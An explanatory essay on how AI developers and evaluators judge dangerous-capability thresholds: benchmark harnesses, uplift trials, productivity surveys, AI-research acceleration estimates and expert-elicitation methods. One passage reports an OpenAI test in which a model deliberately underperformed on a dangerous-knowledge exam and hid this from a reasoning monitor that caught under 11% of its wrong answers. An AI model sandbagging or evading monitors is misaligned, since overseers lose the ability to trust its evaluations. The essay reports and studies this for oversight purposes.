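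The choice of scoring method can move a model across a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks 60 questions about practical laboratory problems, and the company treats a score of 80% as a sign that a model may be dangerous. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show that the model can't answer. OpenAI therefore also counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refusals out of the calculation. OpenAI's method is more cautious for a safety test because it gives the highest score the model could have got if it had answered everything.

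### Two scores for the same games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with humans, who can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record when it gets long.

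The two scores come from different settings for how much Astra reasons, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the second harness.

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, that harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep working out the same game. When OpenAI changed these two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company argued that testers should use the settings its customers use.

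ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It argues that the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games with it. Publishing both seems a reasonable way to end the argument, because nobody disputes either number. The standard harness is needed for comparing two companies' models, but tests for a dangerous ability should use the best harness available, since an attacker would.

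Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% against 7.8%, still a huge improvement. TNW, which had made the same mistake, adds that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

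The magazine Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed five figures on its launch page after publishing it. The rate at which Astra makes things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. He suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score, which would let readers see which explanation fits.

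### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of uplift with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other could not. Both groups tried five tasks modelled on the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, so they couldn't choose an analysis that suited them.

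In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. If the groups were nearly equal in size, this is about 4 people out of 77 against 5 out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have made the results almost identical.

Uplift is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. The models might have cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

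Experts can therefore still disagree about how much AI helps amateurs in a laboratory. But the trial showed that these models did not enable most novices to complete the sequence, although high exam scores might have suggested otherwise.

Developers still rely heavily on exam scores when they classify a model's risk. OpenAI classified Astra as High in biology after the model passed the company's cutoff on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On one of the tests, a set of virology problems, Astra scored 56%, while human experts averaged 22%. OpenAI describes the classification as a precaution and writes that laboratory studies of uplift may eventually change it. Such studies take months, though, and the models Hong and colleagues tested were out of date by the time the study came out.

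### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested how well programmers can judge how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

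AI increased the time the developers needed to complete tasks by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted before starting that it would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

The programmers were a small group working on code they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. The result is therefore poor evidence about programmers in general. It is much better evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI has sped them up at all, even just after doing the work. Companies that ask staff how much faster a model makes them should keep in mind that the answers may be wrong.

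METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer models, but the method no longer gave reliable results. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup could be much larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others left out the tasks they most wanted AI for (METR, 2026). According to METR's February 2026 progress report, many also ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on one task a poor measure of the speedup.

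Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the new numbers as proof of an 18% gain in productivity. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups between 5% and 25%, depending on assumptions about which tasks and developers were missing. METR believes AI probably sped developers up, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

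A randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they become scarcer as AI becomes more useful. METR has since run a survey instead. METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful" and warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. The 2025 trial is a good example of this problem.

### Exploits and cutoffs

The exploits could be the main evidence for the Astra determination because the threshold describes something a model does to a target, and Astra did it. People could mostly accept the results from the simulated network, the time horizons, the puzzle games and the two trials while disagreeing about what they measured, and none of these results settled a determination.

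In Astra's system card, OpenAI also relied on test scores to conclude that the model did not reach the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns, among other things, help for experts who want to create new biological threats. Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests, which used laboratory data and involved tasks such as predicting how changes to a protein would affect its function. Anyone with the data could check the scores, but OpenAI writes that setting the cutoffs was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set three of them. On the fourth test, which concerns the shells of viruses used to deliver genes, Astra scored 0.528 against a preliminary cutoff of 0.600. If the experts who advised OpenAI had preferred a cutoff of 0.5, Astra would have exceeded it.

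The scores may also be too low. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on an exam about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did not hide its reasoning when it knew about the monitor but wasn't told to evade it. But the company concluded that if a model tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This is a reason to doubt the biology rule-out, because a model can fail on purpose. It doesn't cast doubt on the cyber determination, since a model can't fake breaking into a browser.

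## Threshold decisions that rested on judgement

OpenAI at least had scores to compare with its cutoffs when it judged Astra's abilities in biology. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work were *saturated*, meaning its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. So Anthropic asked 16 employees, mainly about whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding.

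### Sixteen employees

Eleven employees chose the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five directly and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR examined this claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested that the report instead say that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

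The choice of whom to contact matters more than the one missing answer. Anthropic contacted only the people who had given worrying answers, so its follow-up could reduce the number of such answers but never increase it. If five employees misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too, for example by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Anthropic could have discovered that only by messaging them as well.

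METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It rated the follow-up as a minor issue.

### What "unlikely" covers

METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. If sixteen engineers each believed a bridge had a 40% chance of collapsing this year, all of them would tick "unlikely" on a form like Anthropic's, and the city could announce that its engineers were unanimous. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

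The form's wording also hinted at the expected result. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for the next risk level). Employees read at the start that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell people the survey's purpose, but suspected that the wording nudged them towards understating what the model could do.

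METR rated the sample size as only a minor issue. This seems right, because another fifty people from the same company would probably have made the same errors.

METR was more worried about calibration, the match between people's stated probabilities and how often they turn out to be right. In its own trial, experienced developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's employees made the same mistake. If they did, they overrated Opus 4.6, and the rule-out was safer than it looked. The employees also had to predict how well the model would work with better tools, and METR especially doubted that people could judge this for a model they had not used much.

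### Faster research without replacing anyone

The same 16 employees reported that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, according to the company SmarterX. The average increase was 152%, which would make them about two and a half times as productive as before, yet almost all of them doubted that the model could replace a junior colleague. These answers are compatible, because a tool can save people many hours of work without being able to do any one person's whole job.

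But they also suggest that Anthropic had asked about the wrong thing. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while humans only choose the research direction. Such systems would not have fully replaced the researchers, but they could make AI progress much faster, which could lead to the dangers Anthropic was trying to rule out. METR rated this gap in the argument as significant.

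Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for other sciences, reasoning that a model that can't automate AI research can't yet automate dangerous research in fields like biology. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how AI performs against experts in each field.

### A conclusion that needed other evidence

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic had shown this. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had been limited to the evidence in the report.

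METR relied mainly on two other sources. One was its own testing, which included time horizons for software tasks and early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode. The other was public experience with Opus 4.6. Customers had been using the model for months by the time of the review, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any science relevant to the risk. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished information, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this information useful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

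The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence that the model could not fully automate a field of research. A company that had done so might want to keep it secret, but it would have trouble hiding the results, and somebody else with the same model would probably have done it too. However, Anthropic released the model on the basis of the survey, before this better evidence was available. If the model had been able to automate research, people might also have learned this after the release, by watching it happen.

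METR published its review in May, three months after the release. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and did not use it.

### What a twelvefold gain means

By then, Anthropic had replaced the threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the new policy put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. The new threshold for automated research can be met by a doubling in the rate of progress, so it covers the kind of acceleration that METR had worried about. Such a doubling is also much harder to measure than whether a model can do a junior researcher's job.

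Employees' self-reports can't measure their productivity. Suppose a researcher spends five days of a ten-day project writing code and the other five waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes her twelve times faster at writing code, the project still takes about 5.4 days, so her research is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even the AI users in METR's survey reported a smaller increase in the value of their work (1.4 to 2 times) than in their speed (a median of three times).

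Reported productivity gains grew quickly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a survey about an early Mythos model. It describes the survey as mostly capturing "vibes", with no clear link to any particular notion of uplift, and questions how Anthropic infers overall progress from it. If Anthropic thinks progress will double only when the survey shows a fortyfold gain, Redwood wants it to say so, because a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a genuine eightfold speedup in labour would be enough to double progress.

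*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express) reports that by October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR regarded these answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into their answers, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

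One METR researcher tried to use a record of the work instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, but AI may well write longer programs for the same job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

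### Is it 2 yet?

In August, Anthropic published a Risk Report covering events up to 15 July. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, found noticeably less conviction behind that estimate because the best tests had saturated. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speedup, but thought AI was a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

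METR had access to the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July, but METR could reasonably say that it might have been crossed because the estimate was so close to 2.

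METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's main public evidence is AECI, an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's best AECI score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

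The estimated speedup depends on how the analyst draws the trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

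Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

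Several numbers were now circulating. The September number comes from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he discusses METR's findings.

| Source | Estimated acceleration | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report, August | less than 2 | not given |
| METR, from the private version of that report | 1.97 | not given |
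| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | at least 1.5 | not given |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | not given |
| METR, 5 November | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

These figures didn't rise through the year, as repeated measurements of one quantity probably would have, so the differences must come partly from the methods and the choice of models. Infobae reports, for example, that METR got a higher figure than the Haiku card because METR included unreleased models.

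### The baseline

Even with a perfect measurement of the current pace, people would still disagree about what to compare it with. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy uses both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year until a new training method, developed without AI, raised the pace to 13. If that pace lasted long enough to count as extended progress, Anthropic would need 26 points a year to double it. A pace of 19 points would be 1.9 times the old rate but only about 1.5 times the new one.

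This matters because both organisations think that something other than AI contributed to the speedup in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, which would easily be the "substantial part" the policy requires. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, and METR considers the number very uncertain.

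Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mention internal disagreements at METR, although the group as a whole believed that the rate of improvement had doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. Her view doesn't contradict that of the researchers who leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed as of July, because the report covered evidence up to October.

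### Mythos 5.2

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards in detail, objected strongly in his review. He pointed out that 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave an acceleration of 2 or more. He argued that if the threshold is 2, a company with those results cannot rule out having crossed it.

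METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement concern slightly different models. METR had data on three unreleased models, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The newest, Model 4, finished training in September or October. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, and METR tested an early version of it that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to stay below the threshold. His only evidence is that the early version was stronger, which could have an innocent explanation. He also thinks Models 3 and 4 are too close in ability for the difference between them to justify Anthropic's conclusion.

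Anthropic argues that its best estimate was below 2 and that Mythos 5.2 still had limitations as a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate research at Anthropic, which is the other way to meet the threshold. But METR found the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic had told METR that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research problems, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Mowshowitz thinks the limitations are easy to overcome and that citing them is motivated reasoning.

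Both sides accept the figure of 1.88 but disagree about who has the burden of proof. If Anthropic must find that progress has probably doubled before it declares the threshold met, 1.88 falls short. If it must treat the threshold as met unless it can confidently rule it out, the result is far too weak to rule it out, because about a third of the refits reach 2. On the February form, an employee who thought the chance was one in three would have ticked "unlikely". OpenAI avoided this problem with Astra in August by announcing that it could not rule out the threshold, which did not commit it to saying whether the threshold had been met.

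Mowshowitz has the better argument about the words "rule out". But the danger at 1.88 can hardly differ much from the danger at 2, so it would be strange if Anthropic's precautions depended heavily on the difference.

The argument mattered much less in practice a day later, when Anthropic, relying on a forecast, declared in its securities filing that the threshold had been met. Zinner traces how the filing changed over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred, and wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

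There is good reason to let a forecast count, because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when the company was developing the models it has now tested. By the time those scores show that the pace of progress has doubled, the company may have been working at the faster pace for months under the old precautions. But the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when, so an outsider who wanted to challenge the finding would have no specific prediction to dispute.

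Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had replied to METR on the day of its report. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he agreed that AI was making Anthropic's researchers faster but thought the effect was hard to quantify precisely. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. That report may explain some of the evidence behind the forecast.

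### Novel weapons

Anthropic has also used overall judgement to decide whether its models reach CB-2, its threshold for helping well-funded teams create novel chemical or biological weapons. An exam about known pathogens would provide little evidence of whether a model can give such help.

Anthropic ran trials of Mythos 5.2 in which participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth metals. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. The earlier estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

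Assuming an eight-hour working day, the graders judged that the model had cut 15 days of work to two. But these figures are people's estimates of how the work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's trial got that kind of estimate badly wrong even about their own work.

The graders were less impressed by the plans themselves, and no submission, for this model or earlier ones, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work, and could not tell which technical details mattered most. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but did not conclude that it had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results,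 agrees with that decision.

How much the weaknesses matter depends on the wording of the threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people Anthropic was worried about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might provide significant uplift to these people but did not meet the new threshold.

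A model with poor judgement is a bad substitute for an expert, so the failures in the trials are strong evidence that the model does not meet the new wording. They are weaker evidence against significant help, which is the old wording, because a well-funded team may have experts who can discard the model's bad ideas and still save weeks of work. The highest-rated submission in the trials came from a team of bacteriophage experts, though one team is little evidence. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every result and still reach opposite conclusions if one used the old wording and the other used the new.

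The trials may also have understated what the model could do. Teams reported significant operational problems, and Anthropic wrote that some of these came from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model's abilities. A determined team with months to work could fix such problems.

### A number in advance

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not name a result that would have changed its answer. The scores went up, and Anthropic decided that they had not gone up enough. If the next model saved 25 working days and one submission got 4 out of 10 for feasibility, Anthropic could again call the improvement modest, and say the same about the model after that. Mowshowitz expects somebody will eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and he is not convinced that trials like these will reveal it in time. He has the same objection to Anthropic's cybersecurity threshold.

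A company that sets a numerical threshold in advance commits itself before it knows which result will be inconvenient. Without a threshold, even honest people can find reasons to discount a result that would delay a product, and they may not notice that they would have accepted the same kind of evidence if it had favoured release. Outsiders also have no published cutoff to compare a score with, so they can't tell whether the company would have called a higher score "not high enough" too.

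Anthropic replies in its policy that it doesn't yet know enough to choose the numbers. Its experience with automated research supports this. Most of the tests for Opus 4.6 had saturated by the time Anthropic needed them, and passing them no longer meant that a model could do a researcher's job. If Anthropic had bound itself to those scores, it might have had to declare that a model could replace its junior researchers when hardly any of them believed it. People who look at all the evidence can notice that a high score came from an easy test, or that a low one came from broken software.

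Setting a number in advance doesn't remove the judgement either. OpenAI set its biology cutoffs partly by asking outside experts, so their opinions influenced where the cutoffs were set instead of how the result was read. Anthropic also named its doubling threshold in advance, and people with access to the same estimate of 1.88 still disagreed about what followed from it.

Anthropic could keep relying on overall judgement and still answer much of the criticism. Before a trial, it could publish a few examples of results that would lead it to declare the threshold met, such as a feasibility score of 7 from a team without experts. It could still depart from these examples, but it would have to explain why. For surveys, it could follow METR's advice and let employees give the chance as a percentage. If all sixteen had written 2%, Anthropic's case for its rule-out would have been much stronger,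 and if several had written 40%, it would have known to keep investigating.

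## Structured elicitation of expert judgement

If Anthropic's sixteen employees had written percentages on the form, someone would still have had to combine them. One person's 40% might have come from weeks of work with Opus 4.6 and another's 2% from a quick guess, but a plain average would give both equal weight. People who assess the risks of nuclear plants, volcanoes and melting ice sheets have faced this problem for decades. Their procedures for expert elicitation specify in advance what the experts see, whether they talk to each other, and how an analyst combines their estimates.

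### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Every expert reads the same briefing and privately writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower ones. The experts can then revise their estimates, and the facilitator can repeat the process for several rounds.

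Anonymity addresses one of Solomon's objections to consensus conferences, that members defer to whoever is most senior. A junior engineer can contradict the head of her department because neither knows who gave which answer. The written reasons also show when experts only appear to disagree, for example because they read the question differently.

The method is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds typically take three to four months. When the US nuclear regulator used expert elicitation to assess five power plants, it needed several hundred experts and several years. An AI company that waited that long to assess a model would have replaced the model before the assessment was finished.

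### Closer together or closer to the truth

In an early Delphi experiment, published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The largest answer was about 100 times the smallest at first, but only about twice the smallest by the end. No such attack ever happened, so nobody found out whether the final answers were any closer to the truth.

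A narrowing like this is called *convergence*, and it can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose the true answer to some question is 90, and five experts first say 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The facilitator tells them that the median is 30, and each moves halfway towards it, to 20, 25, 30, 35 and 65. The expert who was nearly right moves the furthest. The gap between the highest and lowest answers halves, but the median stays at 30 and the mean falls from 40 to 35, away from the true answer.

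Feedback helps if the experts who are wrong change their estimates more than those who are right. That could happen here if the expert who said 100 has a good argument and the others read it. If the group sees only a histogram, she mainly learns that her estimate is far from the others.

### The IDEA protocol

Under the *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), the experts do talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a modified form of Delphi.

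First, each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Then the experts meet to compare estimates and reasons, and a facilitator draws out their disagreements. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate in private, so nobody has to back down in front of the others or pretend to agree. Finally an analyst combines the second estimates.

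Combining them takes some care, because people asked for a best guess tend to give the single most likely value, which can be far from the average. Suppose an expert thinks a gang will most likely attempt 10 attacks a year, but that the number could be as low as 5 or as high as 45. A common formula for the mean gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme:

(5 + 4 × 10 + 45) / 6 = 15.

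An analyst who used only the best guess of 10 would understate this expert's expected number of attacks by a third.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts and weighting them by the results. In his *classical model*, each expert answers a set of *seed questions*, often ten or more, as well as the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. A company could base seed questions on test results it has not yet shown to its staff.

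For each question, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in them. Call those expected shares *p*₁ to *p*₄, and call the shares that actually occur *s*₁ to *s*₄. With *N* seed questions, Cooke measures the mismatch as

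2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

The expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. For four bands, the analyst looks it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her information score is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff.

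Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer 20 seed questions. A perfectly calibrated expert should have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bands. Ben's ranges are too narrow, and 8 of the 20 true answers fall outside them. His mismatch is

40 × (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln ⅔) ≈ 12.4,

and a well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about six times in a thousand. The information scores in the table are invented, and the cutoff is 0.05.

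| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 51% |
| Ben | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cleo | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 49% |

The analyst now asks how likely a certain kind of cyberattack is to cost more than $1 billion next year. Ana says 20%, Ben 80% and Cleo 30%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 43%. With Cooke's weights, it is 25%, because Ben's weight is zero.

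Ben may still be right about the attacks. Cleo missed twice as often as she should have, but 20 questions are too few to rule out bad luck, and her narrower ranges give her nearly as much weight as Ana.

### Does weighting help?

Performance weights nearly always score well on the questions used to set them, because they are fitted to those answers. A fair test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the others. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 for 14 past studies, leaving out one question at a time, and found that performance weights had no reliable advantage over equal weights.

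Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against his method. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it improves his record, so he gets more weight when the method is tested on that question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reported a larger test on 33 studies, in which they left out several questions at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them.

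That is decent evidence that the method works on questions like the seed questions. But Colson and Cooke judged the combined estimates by the same two scores that set the weights, so the advantage might not hold under another measure. A more serious problem for AI safety is that the questions that matter may be nothing like the seed questions. An expert who knows how often hackers broke into hospital computer systems last year may be no better than her colleagues at predicting what a model will do next year, and nobody can check her prediction until then.

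### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranked the dangers of AI using a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, with three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from privacy violations to weapons, and each expert rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments.

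For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% probability of causing catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12% with "pragmatic" precautions. Without new precautions, the average probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

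Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% average. The interval measures how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. It would be just as narrow if all such experts shared a mistake, so it doesn't show how accurate the average is. The average can also hide disagreement, since a panel would average 21.5% if half its members said 3% and the other half said 40%. Saeri and colleagues write that the experts did disagree sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

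Saeri and colleagues defined consensus for ratings but not for these probabilities. The experts rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (A supplement to the paper gives the second figure as 50%.) A median rating of "moderately vulnerable" can therefore count as a consensus even if some experts answered "minimally" and others "highly".

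Experts agreed most about the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain part of this difference, because experts who would rate the public far above "extremely vulnerable" have no higher option to choose.

The paper doesn't establish that the experts converged, because it reports their final answers but not how the spread of answers changed from round to round. Experts could revise their answers in each round, but the form was pre-filled with their previous ones, which made it easy to change nothing. Only 214 experts, or 79%, completed all three rounds. If the 58 who left had unusual views, the spread would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind. The data are public, so somebody could check this by tracking only the experts who stayed.

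The panel also wasn't a random sample, since some experts nominated themselves. People who choose to work on a risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of those who named their type of employer, only nine worked at a company building the most advanced models, so few could have seen the kind of private evidence that METR saw at Anthropic.

### Facts and blame

Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement in their results about who is vulnerable to a risk from disagreement about who is responsible for it. The first is mostly factual, so better evidence could settle it, while the second is mostly about values.

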